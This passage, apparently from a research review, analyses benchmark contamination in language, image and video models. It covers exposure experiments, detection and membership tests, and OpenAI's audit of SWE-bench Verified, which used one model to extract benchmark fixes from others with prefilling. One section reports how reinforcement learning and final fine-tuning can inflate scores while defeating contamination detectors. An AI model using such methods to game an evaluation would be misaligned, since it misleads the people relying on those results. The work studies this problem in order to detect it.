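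Godey and colleagues had expected larger gains. They suggest that the rest of the training mix kept the model from fitting the test data too closely. But the idea that late contamination brings only modest gains fits their smaller models much better than their largest. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the contaminated version outscored the comparison version by 0.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 4.4 points at 8 billion and 15.0 points at 24 billion. Size may not fully explain this pattern, because the three runs also differed in the amount and mix of training data, and the comparison versions did not exactly match the contaminated ones.

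The late training also raised scores on some tests that were not in the mix. When test data made up 16% of the mix, the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 39.4% to 56.3% on CareQA, a set of healthcare questions, but changed little on three others.

Late exposure to test items can have a far larger effect when no other data is mixed in. In *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) took models that answer questions about images and fine-tuned them only on the test items. Qwen2-VL-7B's score rose from 62.0% to 89.9% after one pass and to 99.0% after three. LLaVA-v1.5-7B's score rose only from 37.8% to 50.7% after three passes.

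Park and colleagues then used an image generator to change the pictures so that a different answer was correct, for example by changing a speed limit from 35 to 45. The clean Qwen model scored 78.2% on the changed images, which were somewhat easier than the originals. The exposed model, which had scored 99.0% on the originals, scored only 56.0% on the changed images, so exposure had made it worse at reading new pictures.

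### How later training hides the traces

Companies usually keep training a model after any stage in which it may have seen test material, and this may remove the signs of exposure but not the gain in score. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, studied this in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ordinary problems plus half of the questions from six mathematics and science benchmarks, with worked answers from a stronger model. The fine-tuned model averaged 47.23% on the six benchmarks, against 38.41% for a matching model trained without the benchmark questions, a gain of 8.82 points. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gain was 7.43 points.

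At this stage, detectors could still pick out many of the seen questions. Wang and colleagues scored each detector by how often it ranked a seen question above an unseen one, so 50% is chance. The best detector scored 89%, and a simple one based on the model's loss scored 75%. The researchers then briefly trained the contaminated Qwen model on clean questions with reinforcement learning, and these scores fell to 80% and 61%. After 156 training steps, the loss-based detectors were close to chance.

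Most of the contaminated model's advantage remained after reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues report an advantage of 7.14 points, but they compare the contaminated model after reinforcement learning with a clean counterpart that received no reinforcement learning. The clean counterpart that received the same reinforcement learning scored 40.53%, against 45.55% for the contaminated model, so the fairer figure is 5.02 points.

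The researchers traced the loss of evidence to clipping, the part of the algorithm that limits how far one update can change the probability of an answer. The detectors work because a contaminated model is more confident on questions it has seen. Reinforcement learning with clipping raised confidence more on the unseen questions, which closed the gap between the two groups. When they removed clipping, the loss-based detector lost only about 2 points instead of 14. Further fine-tuning on clean data did not hide the traces, so extra training alone was not the cause.

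Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned four finished reasoning models on test items alone as a final training step, which raised their average scores by between 2.7 and 11.8 points. The detector that had reached 89% in the earlier experiment now averaged under 59%. The models became more confident on both seen and unseen questions, which fits the gains on unseen mysteries in the MuSR experiment. A developer could therefore inflate a score and leave little evidence, even for detectors that use the model's probabilities. Someone testing a closed model often has less information than those detectors use.

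### Why the results differ

The experiments had different results on questions that the models had not seen. Schaeffer and colleagues found that exposure did not help even on reworded questions, while Spiesberger and colleagues found gains of 20 points on new ones. Model size and task format probably explain most of this difference. A model with 344 million parameters can hardly do competition mathematics, so it can only reproduce answers it has memorized. Models with 7 billion parameters already have some of the skill, and worked answers to half a test can teach them how to approach the other half. Transfer was narrower in Singh's tasks, where the reworded questions kept the customer code and the remembered value was still correct.

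The studies also differ on how much exposure it takes to raise scores. The largest model in the MATH experiments achieved near-perfect scores when 100 copies of the test made up about 2% of its training text, whereas the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model needed 16% just to match a rival. Godey and colleagues suggest timing as an explanation, since their models saw the test data only at the end of training. But Park and colleagues also exposed their models late, and those models reached 99%, so the rest of the training mix seems to matter at least as much. *The Contamination Paradox* offers a similar explanation, in which memorisation depends on a model's size and on how much memorising the test reduces its overall training loss. That reduction is small if the test is a tiny share of the data.

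The results on forgetting conflict less than they seem to. In the MATH experiments, training on fresh text reduced word-for-word recall. The models in the reasoning experiments had probably learned ways of solving the problems, which don't depend on exact wording, and their reinforcement learning was brief. Neither study shows that later training always removes the effects of contamination, or that it never does.

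Experiments that start from public models also have a weakness. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some of these models can already reproduce complete test questions and reference answers. If both twins have already trained on the test, the comparison measures only the effect of training on it again, which may be smaller than the effect of training on it for the first time. This affects the ZebraLogic results above, because many of the "unseen" puzzles were already in Olmo 3's training data.

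### Closed models, sources and video

None of these gains can simply be subtracted from a closed model's score. The models in the experiments have at most 31 billion parameters, and most have far fewer. The share of test material in the training data also differs greatly. Spiesberger and colleagues note that some of Meta's Llama 4 models trained on 30 trillion tokens. One copy of the MATH test would make up about one token in 21 million of that data, compared with about one in 5,000 for the largest model in the MATH experiments. The smaller share suggests a smaller effect, but larger models memorise more, and popular tests appear online many times.

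Filtering could further raise the share of test material in training data. Godey and colleagues hid 35 items from three benchmarks among almost 100,000 web documents and ranked them all with several programs that developers use to select high-quality text. One program, which helped select the training data for OLMo 2, placed every item from two of the benchmarks in the top 5%. A developer who kept only that top 5% would make leaked items like these up to 20 times as common in the remaining data.

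A company could measure the effect in its own models. *Spiking the training data to adjust for test set contamination* proposes that developers insert some test items into the training data at known rates, then use the model's results on those items to correct its score for accidental exposure. This would cost far less than training a second full model without the test items, but only the company can do it.

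The main experiments also expose models to test items, or to problems with the same solution. For a benchmark made from films or YouTube clips, the more common worry is that a model has seen the source film or clip. There is less evidence about this kind of exposure, although the GPT-2 Large experiments mentioned earlier suggest that it can matter.

Godey and colleagues provide a more recent comparison, but without an otherwise identical model trained without the test material. They used HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the right continuation of a passage, drawn from WikiHow articles and video captions. For 19% of the WikiHow items, they found the end of the passage followed by its correct continuation in OLMo 2's training data. The OLMo 2 model with about a billion parameters scored 76.7% on these items and 72.4% on the full WikiHow set. Other models, most of them trained on different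 data, also scored 0.5 to 2.6 points higher on these items than on the full WikiHow set, so some of OLMo 2's 4.3-point difference probably reflects easier questions.

There appears to be no published experiment of this kind on video models, whether they answer questions about clips or generate them. The closest is the image experiment by Park and colleagues, which also used complete test items. LabInstruct would allow a direct test. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of an open-weight generator on the source clips for half of the benchmark's 81 videos and another copy on the clips for the other half, then run both on all 204 tasks. They would need to divide the benchmark by video, because tasks cut from the same video share a bench and equipment. For each task, only one copy would have trained on the source clip. Comparing the two copies' scores would show how much training on a clip raises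 the score for that generator and that amount of training, but not whether Seedance 2.0 or Wan 3.0 had trained on the clip.

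## Tests of whether closed models can reproduce the source

People outside the company with access to a closed model can't search its training data, but they can try to make the model reproduce test material. If it writes out a developer's bug fix, or the second half of an exam question, that it could not have worked out from the prompt, its training data must have contained that text in some form.

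### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test of this kind. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 coding tasks, each based on a bug report and its fix on GitHub. The model never sees the tests used to judge its fix. Some of these tests failed before the developer's change and passed afterwards, and the rest check that nothing else has broken.

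OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three closed models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 received the task's ID, its description, the developer's fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details of them. It could change the instructions and the question, and write the opening words of the model's reply (prefilling). After every turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the reply contained, and GPT-5 adjusted its approach.

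Because GPT-5 had the answers, its questions could have revealed them. OpenAI therefore had a second judge model check every case of strong recall for such leaks, and its staff read through the examples it published.

In the clearest example, GPT-5 told Gemini 3 Flash nothing about the bug except the task's ID. The task came from Django, a toolkit for building websites, and the bug let usernames end in a line break. Gemini described the bug, gave the right file and line numbers, and wrote out the repair, which swaps one symbol for a stricter one in two places. The ID consists of a project name and a number, so a model could not work out these details from it.

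The other two published examples are weaker evidence. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word from Astropy, an astronomy library. But the developer's fix deleted those lines, so they were in the public code before the fix existed. The quotation proves exposure to the source but not necessarily to the fix. GPT-5.2 reproduced a two-line fix after GPT-5 had quoted part of the task description. The fix includes a check for a missing password that the quotation did not mention, but a good programmer might have added the same check.

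### From recall to a higher score

A model that recites a fix when questioned may not use it in the test. OpenAI's best evidence that recall affects scores came from GPT-5.2's attempts at the tasks. The model had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, including one from Django whose tests require a new option, `edit_only`, that the task description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had perhaps added `edit_only` around version 4.1 or 4.2, and that the hidden tests would check new behaviour. OpenAI links this information to Django's release notes, which list the changes in each version. If that is right, exposure to the source was enough to help with the task, even if the model had never seen the benchmark.

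The audit also found material flaws in 59.4% of 138 tasks, but this figure doesn't measure how many tasks models had seen. OpenAI picked the 138 tasks because an earlier model, o3, had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that the description left open. For example, one task's tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so many correct solutions fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention. The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks and amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

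Recall is easier to notice when a task's description is incomplete. If a test requires a name that the description doesn't mention, a model can hardly pass without remembering the name or guessing it. When the description is complete, a fix from memory may look the same as one from reasoning.

This evidence does not show how much of a score comes from recall. The 31 near-impossible tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, but GPT-5.2 may have solved some of them without recall, and it may have used recall on ordinary tasks. OpenAI did not publish the number of tasks on which each model showed strong recall, and even that number would not show how many of those tasks the model could have solved anyway. OpenAI's conclusion that rising scores increasingly reflect exposure therefore goes further than its published evidence, though its decision to stop reporting the scores seems reasonable. The same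 probing found rarer and milder recall on SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark OpenAI now recommends, which suggests that the method does not find strong recall everywhere.

Persistent questioning may also bring out more recall than a model shows in normal use. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, compared the two in three open-data models, where they could check every output against the training data. When they prompted a model with the first 50 tokens of a training document, the longest stretch its output shared with the training data averaged 25 to 32 tokens. With ordinary sentences as prompts, the average was 13 to 18. A benchmark task is probably closer to the first case, because the prompt contains text from the source. But with no prompt at all, the models often reproduced as much training text as they did from the 50-token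 openings. Most of it was duplicated licences, code and templates, so the amount a model reproduces depends heavily on how common the text is.

### Completing an exam question

Prefix completion is a simpler test that needs no second model to ask the questions. The tester gives a model the beginning of a test item and compares its continuation with the real one. Lee, Son and colleagues (2026) used it in *KMMMU* to check a benchmark of 3,466 questions with images, all from Korean examinations. They gave GPT-5-Mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash the image and the first 35% of a question, and asked for the rest. They left out questions of 150 tokens or fewer, which often open with generic instructions. In half of the runs they also named the exam and its year, in case this helped the model reproduce the text. A judge model rated each continuation from 0 to 100 for exactness and marked refusals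 and invented content.

GPT-5-Mini refused at least 94% of the time on every type of exam, and Gemini 3 Pro at least 79%. Gemini 3 Flash made more attempts:

| Results for Gemini 3 Flash | Exactness, no hint | Exactness, with hint | Refusals, no hint (%) | Refusals, with hint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil service exams | 14.2 | 13.1 | 17.5 | 24.7 |
| Job competency exams | 10.1 | 6.5 | 29.1 | 50.2 |
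| Technical qualifications | 15.7 | 18.6 | 19.7 | 15.6 |
| Olympiads | 10.5 | 10.9 | 23.1 | 37.6 |

Lee and colleagues see no strong evidence that memorised questions drive the scores, since the continuations were mostly poor and the hint did not consistently improve them, but they cannot rule out exposure.

But the averages mix refusals with real attempts, which may hide some effect of the hint. On the Olympiad questions, exactness barely changed while refusals rose by more than 14 points. If refusals scored about zero, the continuations Gemini 3 Flash attempted improved from roughly 14 to 17, which is still far from faithful reproduction. Exactness was highest for the technical qualifications, the only exams the researchers had collected by crawling the web, as one would expect if web exposure helped. But those questions may just be more predictable. To tell the difference, the researchers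 would have needed to run the same test on exam questions the models could not have seen.

The refusals are a bigger problem. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the two models that refused almost every request, had the highest score of the nine closed models on the benchmark's hardest questions, at 52.4%, so its exposure matters most for the ranking. A developer may train a model not to reproduce documents at length, and such a model would refuse whether or not it had memorised the exam. The test also covers only the questions, so a model that remembered an answer key but not the wording of the questions would seem unexposed.

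### Membership tests

A membership test checks whether a text was in a model's training data without requiring the model to recite it. The more accurate tests usually need the probability the model assigns to each token, which few companies reveal.

Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, introduced one such test, CoDeC. It relies on the fact that examples usually help a model with unfamiliar material. If a model has never seen a certain exam, one question from it gives a useful idea of the style of the next. If the model trained on the exam, the extra question offers little that is new and can disrupt the memorised wording. CoDeC measures the model's confidence in each text *x* of a dataset, first alone and then with another text from the same dataset in front of it:

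$$\Delta(x) = \log p(x \mid \text{other text}) - \log p(x)$$

Here log *p* is the average log-probability per token. The score is the percentage of texts, such as exam questions, for which Δ is negative, meaning the added text made the model less confident.

Zawalski and colleagues tried this on 13 models with known training data and reported an AUC of 99.9%, meaning the test almost always ranked a seen dataset above an unseen one (50% is chance). A simple test based on the model's loss reached 75.7%. They advise treating any score above 80% as a warning sign, but say a high score does not prove the dataset was in the training data. A model fine-tuned on part of MMLU, a collection of exam questions, also scored high on MMLU questions it had not seen. A warning is therefore hard for a benchmark's makers to interpret, because training on similar exams or synthetic exercises could also cause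 it.

When the researchers applied CoDeC to more than 40 recent models, most had CoDeC scores well below 80% on common benchmarks. The largest models generally had the lowest scores, which the researchers take as a sign that bigger models generalise more and rely less on memory. This interpretation fits poorly with the earlier evidence that larger models memorise more. The test may instead become less sensitive as models improve.

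Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, adapted the idea so that it needs only a model's outputs. At chosen points in a text, they ask the model for the next token twice, once with related texts from the dataset in front and once without. They then look only at the points where the added texts changed whether the model got the token right. The contamination score is

$$S = \frac{\text{correct predictions that became wrong}}{\text{all predictions that changed between right and wrong}}$$

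In one patent a small model had trained on, the added texts made 11 correct predictions wrong and corrected 2 wrong ones, so *S* is 11/13, or about 0.85. In a newer patent, they made 1 correct prediction wrong and corrected 10, so *S* is about 0.09. Only about a tenth of positions change in this way, so Lau and colleagues save queries by testing 16 positions per text, chosen from wording the text shares with the added texts. With 100 texts, this takes at most 3,200 queries.

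On 11 models with known training data, the method had an AUC of 0.952 for whole datasets, compared with 0.961 for CoDeC and 0.56 to 0.73 for three older methods that use only outputs. Its AUC for single documents was only about 0.74, so it needs many texts to work well and is much better at judging a whole benchmark than at identifying which items leaked. Fine-tuning the models to follow instructions mostly left the signal intact, but the researchers did not test the kind of reinforcement learning that hid exposure in experiments by Wang and colleagues.

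In both studies, the unseen datasets were newer than the training data, so part of the separation may reflect differences between old and new texts. Lau and colleagues reply that a difference in subject alone would not explain why related texts make predictions worse. That seems right, but it does not show how much of the accuracy would remain without the difference in dates.

### Membership tests on closed models

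The results are much worse on the models that evaluators most want to check. When Lau and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the models mostly replied as assistants instead of continuing the text. Without the added texts, 93% of replies were like this, and the expected token appeared at only about 1% of positions. The researchers call the audit of both models unreliable. They also tested Kimi-K2.6 and two DeepSeek models through public interfaces, using only their outputs. Datasets that these models had probably trained on scored about the same as material from 2026.

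Even MMLU, which has been online for years, scored no higher than the new material on any of the five models. This is probably because a strong model predicts most of a familiar text correctly with or without help, so only a few predictions change and the score is based on very little data. The method also depends on prefilling, which some companies no longer allow with their newest models.

Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, found a related problem with four other tests that use only a model's outputs. They compared passages from papers and Wikipedia articles of 2020, which the models had probably seen, with passages from late 2024 and 2025. On six models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the AUC was between 0.42 and 0.57. In one test, a model has to pick out the original passage when it is shown with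 three paraphrases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 91.8% of the older papers but also on 82.3% of papers written after its training cutoff, so it could evidently tell an original from a paraphrase without having read the paper. An evaluator who had tested only the older papers might have mistaken the result for strong evidence of memory.

The strongest sign of memorization came from a test that hid every name in a passage and asked the model to fill them in. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 45.8% of the names right in the older papers and 36.2% in the newer ones. But names from 2020 have had longer to appear in other papers, so the gap does not show that the model had trained on those particular passages. Janicki and colleagues could not check whether it had, because they had to assume which papers were in the training data.

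### Copies of training videos

A video generator can reproduce the look of a training clip, its movement, or both. *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines content memorisation as replicating a training video's frame in at least one generated frame, apart from minor changes such as cropping or scaling. Motion memorisation occurs when things move in nearly the same way as in a training video over several consecutive frames, even if they look different. For example, a generator trained on a clip of a red flag might produce a blue flag that ripples identically.

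To measure content, the researchers use a model trained to detect copied images. It converts each frame into a list of numbers, and the similarity of two frames is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 if they match perfectly. With *G<sub>i</sub>* as the frames of the generated video and *T<sub>j</sub>* as those of the training video, the score is that of the closest pair:

$$\text{content similarity} = \max_{i,j}\,\text{sim}(G_i, T_j)$$

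For motion, they compute the optical flow, the direction and distance that each point moves from one frame to the next. If *S<sub>i,j</sub>* is the average similarity between the flow after frame *i* of one video and the flow after frame *j* of the other, the score for *k* consecutive steps is

$$\text{motion similarity} = \max_{i,j}\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{n=0}^{k-1} S_{i+n,\,j+n}$$

A slow camera sweep looks much the same in any video, so the researchers filter out sweeps and still scenes. They count a video as copied if its content score is above 0.4 or its motion score over three steps is above 0.5. To check the scores, they had people label 1,000 generated videos as memorised or not. Both scores agreed well with the labels, with an AUC of 0.995 for content and 0.974 for motion. Without the filter, the AUC for motion was only 0.758.

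Chen and colleagues then tried to extract training clips from four generators that had trained on WebVid-10M, a public collection of captioned videos. They prompted the models with 500 captions from the most heavily duplicated videos. ModelScope copied content in 18.0% of its outputs and motion in 33.1%, and LaVie had similar rates. VideoCrafter1 and VideoCrafter2 copied content in about 4% of outputs and motion in around 20%. The models are old and the conditions were chosen to trigger copying, so these rates are a poor guide to how often a current generator would copy a rarely viewed laboratory clip. They do show that generators trained on large collections can copy from them.

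*VidLeaks* (2026) argues that optical flow is an unreliable measure because generators learn the general texture of a movement rather than its exact path. It proposes running the same prompt several times and measuring how much the development of the scene varies, on the theory that a generator will be more consistent with videos it trained on. This may work poorly when the generator also receives an opening frame, as in LabInstruct, because the frame itself would make the results more alike.

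### Closed and open video generators

*VMDT* (Potter, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave 1,000 captions from WebVid-10M to three closed video generators (Luma, Pika and Nova Reel) and four open-weight ones, and measured how closely the generated frames matched the original videos. Each generator's score is the average of its ten closest matches, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The scores ranged from 0.217 for Nova Reel to 0.252 for VideoCrafter2. The two groups scored almost the same on average, with 0.234 for the closed models and 0.235 for the open-weight ones.

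The result suggests that none of the seven generators routinely copied these videos. It does not show that closed models memorise as little of their own training data as open-weight models do, because nobody outside the companies knows whether Luma, Pika or Nova Reel trained on WebVid-10M. A closed model that had not trained on it would get a low score even if it had memorised thousands of other clips.

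The averages could also hide a few exact copies. If a generator copied 10 of the 1,000 videos perfectly and scored 0.23 on the rest, its average would rise by less than 0.008, smaller than the gap between VideoCrafter2 and the next generator. Some of VideoCrafter2's videos contained watermarks from copyrighted training data. A watermark is good evidence that a generator trained on a particular supplier's footage, but it does not show which clips it used.

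### Comparing an output with the benchmark's own clip

To find out whether a generated video is a copy, a tester would have to compare it with every training video. This is possible only if the training set is public, and even then it is laborious. Barmina and colleagues needed at least 60,000 hours of processor time and 52 terabytes of storage to make one language model's training text searchable. If the training set is not public, a tester can still compare outputs with another collection, as *Copyright Leakage Detection in AI Generated Videos* (2026) proposes for finding copyrighted material, but will miss copies of any original that is not in that collection.

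The makers of a benchmark have an easier task because they only need to check their own clips, which they already have. In LabInstruct, they could compare each generated video with the rest of the real recording. But the measures described above would need changes. The generator receives the recording's opening frame, and the content measure looks for the single closest pair of frames, so almost any output would count as a copy. Leaving out the first frame would not be enough, since later frames show the same bench and equipment. Motion is also partly constrained, since a finger has only a few natural ways to reach the "ZERO" button on a scale.

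Details of the real clip are useful evidence when neither the instruction nor the first frame determines them. Suppose that a second person in a striped sleeve reaches in from the left and takes a flask away, and that nothing in the instruction or first frame suggests this. If a generator produced the striped sleeve and the missing flask, especially in several separate runs, coincidence would be a poor explanation. Reproducing a label that comes into view when someone turns a bottle would be equally good evidence. Most short clips may contain no such detail, so the method would probably apply to only some of the 204 tasks.

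Evaluators can also alter the opening frame. Chen and colleagues describe earlier work by Rahman and colleagues, who gave generators the first frame of a training video and then flipped or cropped versions of it. The generators produced high-quality videos from the original frame and videos with visible errors from the altered ones, which Rahman and colleagues attributed to memorised motion. Chen and colleagues object that video quality is an indirect measure and can vary for other reasons. For instance, flipping a laboratory scene reverses the writing on every label and display, which might cause errors even if the generator had never seen the clip.

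Proof that a generator had copied a clip would show that it had trained on that clip in some form, but not how much that training affected its score. The generator might have carried out the same step correctly anyway, just as GPT-5.2 might have fixed some of the Django bugs even if it had not memorized them.

### Why a failed test proves little

Successful reproduction proves exposure if the model could not have guessed the material, found it with a search tool or picked it up from the prompt. A long match is stronger evidence than a short one because chance cannot explain it. Many of the outputs that Barmina and colleagues found in full in the training data were phrases such as "Thank you!". Lau and colleagues write that evidence from outputs alone cannot prove that specific data was used in training. This is true of membership scores, which similar texts can raise, but it is too cautious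 for a case like the repair Gemini reproduced, if "specific data" means the content. The repair must have been in the training data, though Gemini could have learned it from GitHub, the benchmark or another page that quoted it.

Failure to reproduce a source is much weaker evidence than success, because a model that trained on the source can still fail for many reasons. It may refuse, or the tester may not have found the right prompt. The model may also have learned the source's content but not its wording, which could raise its score on film questions without enabling it to reproduce the text.

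How much a failure should count depends on how often the test works. Let *π* be the probability of exposure before the test, and let *q* be the probability that the test succeeds if the model was exposed. If the test never succeeds on an unexposed model, the probability of exposure after a failure is

$$P(\text{exposed} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{\pi(1-q)}{1-\pi q}$$

Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that a generator did or did not train on a clip. If the test would detect training in 90% of the cases where it occurred, a failure to reproduce the clip lowers the probability of training from 50% to about 9%. If the test would detect only 4%, roughly the rate at which the two VideoCrafter models copied content, the same failure lowers the probability only to 49%. That 4% came from heavily duplicated videos, and the detection rate is probably lower still for a clip that few people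 have posted. To measure the detection rate for a closed model, an evaluator would need clips that the model is known to have trained on, and only the company can supply those.

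## Asking the question without the video, image or data

Evaluators can also run an input-withheld test, which gives the model a benchmark's questions and any answer options, but not the film, X-ray or data file the questions are about. With four options, a model that is only guessing should be right about 25% of the time. A model that does clearly better must be getting some answers from memory or from clues in the wording. The test works on any closed model that answers questions, and unlike prefix completion, it doesn't require the model to recite anything.

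Accuracy without the input, or blind accuracy, includes lucky guesses. Suppose a model either knows the answer or picks an option at random. With *b* as its blind accuracy, *g* as the chance rate and *k* as the share of questions it can answer without the input,

$$b = k + (1-k)\,g \quad\text{and so}\quad k = \frac{b-g}{1-g}$$

A blind accuracy of 40% on four-option questions gives a *k* of 0.20. The earlier bound needs a value for *e*, the share of items on which exposure helps, and *k* is an imperfect estimate of it. *k* can be too high because it includes answers the model worked out from the wording, or too low because the model may remember some answers only when it sees the video.

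### Film questions answered from the title

Bamman and colleagues asked three closed models all 779 of their film questions, giving them only each film's title and year. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 39.4% correctly, Claude Opus 4.7 40.7% and GPT-5.5 38.8%, so *k* was about a fifth for each. They also cite an earlier film benchmark by Zaranis and colleagues, on which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66.3% from the title and release date. Guessing would give 50%, so *k* was about a third.

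To remove the effect, Bamman and colleagues ranked the questions by how many of the three models had answered them correctly. They then added questions to the set, starting with those no model got right, until the models' average blind accuracy reached 25%, which kept 628 questions. Judging by the published percentages, all three models had answered nearly all of the 151 discarded questions correctly. Three models guessing independently would all be right on about 12 of the original 779 questions, so luck explains few of these agreements.

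The filter removed 38.9% of the questions about representation, such as whether two named women talk to each other about something other than a man. It removed only 13.0% of the questions about setting. This suggests that some answers came from memory of what people have written about the films, though questions about representation may also be easier to guess.

Running the test with and without the title would help separate the two explanations. The wording offers the same clues both times, so a higher score with the title would point to recall. If a model scored 40% with the title and 32% without it, about eight points would come from recall prompted by the title. The evaluator would also have to replace names that identify the film, since a question about Hildy and Earl Williams gives away *His Girl Friday* without the title. Bamman and colleagues do not report a run without titles on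 all 779 questions, so nobody can split the 15 points above chance this way.

They did test the 628 remaining questions without the film, using smaller models from the same three companies and two open-weight models. Accuracy ranged from 20.4% to 26.6%. They describe the input as "question only", which suggests that these models did not get the title, so this was probably a weaker test of recall than the original filter. Even so, Gemini 3 Flash rose from 26.6% to 61.1% when it had the full film, so most of its score depended on having the film, though not necessarily on understanding it.

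### How far guessing can go

A study of medical images shows how well a model can do without seeing the input or remembering the test. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) use the term "mirage reasoning" for cases where a model describes an image it was never given and reasons from that description. They asked leading models 200 questions about missing images, and on average the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. For example, Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate number.

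The researchers then trained a small text-only model, with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 practice questions from ReXVQA, a benchmark about chest X-rays, with all the images removed. On test questions it had not seen, the model beat every leading model they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The base model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so earlier exposure to the test is very unlikely. The model must have learned patterns in how the benchmark's makers wrote questions and wrong answers. High accuracy without the images therefore doesn't prove that a model has seen the test items, although a closed model could have learned the same patterns from the public practice questions.

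Asadi and colleagues also tested four closed models on six image and video benchmarks. Without the images or frames, the models kept on average 70–80% of their normal accuracy. This ratio exaggerates the problem because it counts lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions, so a model that scored 70% with the images and guessed at random without them would keep 71% of its accuracy. On MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions with five options, GPT-5.1 scored 43.8% without images and 61.5% with them, a ratio of 71%. Subtracting the 20% expected from guessing from both scores reduces the ratio to 57%, which is still high for a test of reading images.

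The researchers also state that the text contributed more to every model's accuracy than the images did. By their own counts, this is false for Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA, where it scored 32% without images and 68.8% with them.

Small changes in the instructions also affected blind accuracy. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. They suggest that a model which assumes an image is present can use hidden patterns that it ignores when guessing. The warning may instead have made the model more cautious, and the study did not examine why accuracy fell. Either way, an evaluator who uses only one form of instruction may underestimate what the model can do blind.

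Naming the benchmark in the instructions raised Gemini 3 Pro's blind accuracy on two medical tests. The name gives no information about the missing image, so this gain is better evidence of exposure than a high blind score. But it may come from familiarity with the benchmark's style rather than memory of particular answers.

### Long videos and reordered options

In *LongVT*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested two open-weight models for exposure to video benchmarks. They removed all the frames in one run, and in another they kept the frames but changed which letter went with which answer. Their own benchmark, VideoSIAH-Eval, in the last row, has 652 open-ended questions, so there are no options to reorder.

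| Accuracy (%) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, normal | No frames | Reordered | Qwen3-VL-8B, normal | No frames | Reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMME | 64.3 | 40.1 | 56.0 | 69.3 | 44.1 | 69.0 |
| VideoMMMU, adaptation | 35.7 | 27.0 | 31.6 | 40.7 | 35.1 | 38.7 |
| VideoMMMU, comprehension | 44.3 | 38.3 | 40.3 | 60.3 | 39.3 | 47.7 |
| VideoMMMU, perception | 54.7 | 39.3 | 67.0 | 71.3 | 46.7 | 69.3 |
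| VideoSIAH-Eval | 33.8 | 12.7 | – | 46.6 | 0.0 | – |

Without frames, both models did far better than chance, which is 25% on VideoMME and roughly 10–16% on the comprehension and perception questions. The video added only six points to Qwen2.5-VL's score on the comprehension questions. Yang and colleagues conclude that the older benchmarks have leaked severely, but the chest X-ray experiment shows that good guessing can produce results like these.

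Their own benchmark gives another reason for doubt. They wrote its questions using video descriptions from a larger Qwen2.5-VL model, so the 7B model had almost certainly finished training before the questions existed. It still answered 12.7% of them correctly without frames, more than a third of its normal score. It must have guessed those answers or memorized information about the source videos.

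Qwen3-VL scored zero on the same questions, which Yang and colleagues take as proof that their benchmark has not leaked. But they also found that the model had responded with refusals or repetitive code. As with the Korean exam questions, a refusal does not show what a model has memorized.

The reordering test is meant to detect a narrower kind of recall, in which a model has memorised the letter of the right answer. Such a model will fail if the right answer moves from A to C. Qwen2.5-VL's score on VideoMME fell by 8.3 points, but Qwen3-VL's barely changed. On the perception questions, Qwen2.5-VL improved by 12.3 points after the reordering, which memorised letters cannot explain. If the order of the options can change a score by that much, the fall on VideoMME is weak evidence of memorised letters. The test also cannot detect a model that remembers the text of the right answer, since such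 a model would choose the same text under any letter.

### Tasks with answers too exact to guess

Guessing matters much less when the answer is a list of exact numbers. In *LongDS-Bench*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) made 68 data-analysis tasks, with 2,225 questions in total, from notebooks on Kaggle, where people share data and analysis code. They changed the analyses so that the notebooks would not contain the answers. For example, a question might require recalculating a result with a different cutoff for who counts as an active user.

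Without the data files, GPT-5.4 scored 1.72% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 1.24%, compared with 43.50% and 31.97% with them. Direct recall of the answers can therefore explain very little of either model's performance. The test provides much weaker evidence about whether the models had trained on the notebooks. A model that had trained on several analyses of a popular Netflix data set might have learned which columns need cleaning and which calculations work well. This would help only after it had opened the file, so its score without the data would stay near zero.

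Xu and colleagues also compared the tasks with their source notebooks. On average, only 0.94% of the sequences of 13 words or symbols in a task appeared in its notebook. The overlap shows how much they had changed the material, but not whether a model had trained on it.

The scoring rule can also change how important the missing input appears. In *MultivationBench*, Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) ask models to select one or more motives for a character's behaviour, using picture stories drawn partly from films. When they removed the pictures but kept the written story, Gemini 3 Flash's partial-credit score fell only from 53.7% to 49.2%, but the share of questions on which it chose exactly the right set of motives fell from 35.7% to 13.6%. An evaluator who saw only the partial-credit score might conclude that the pictures hardly mattered.

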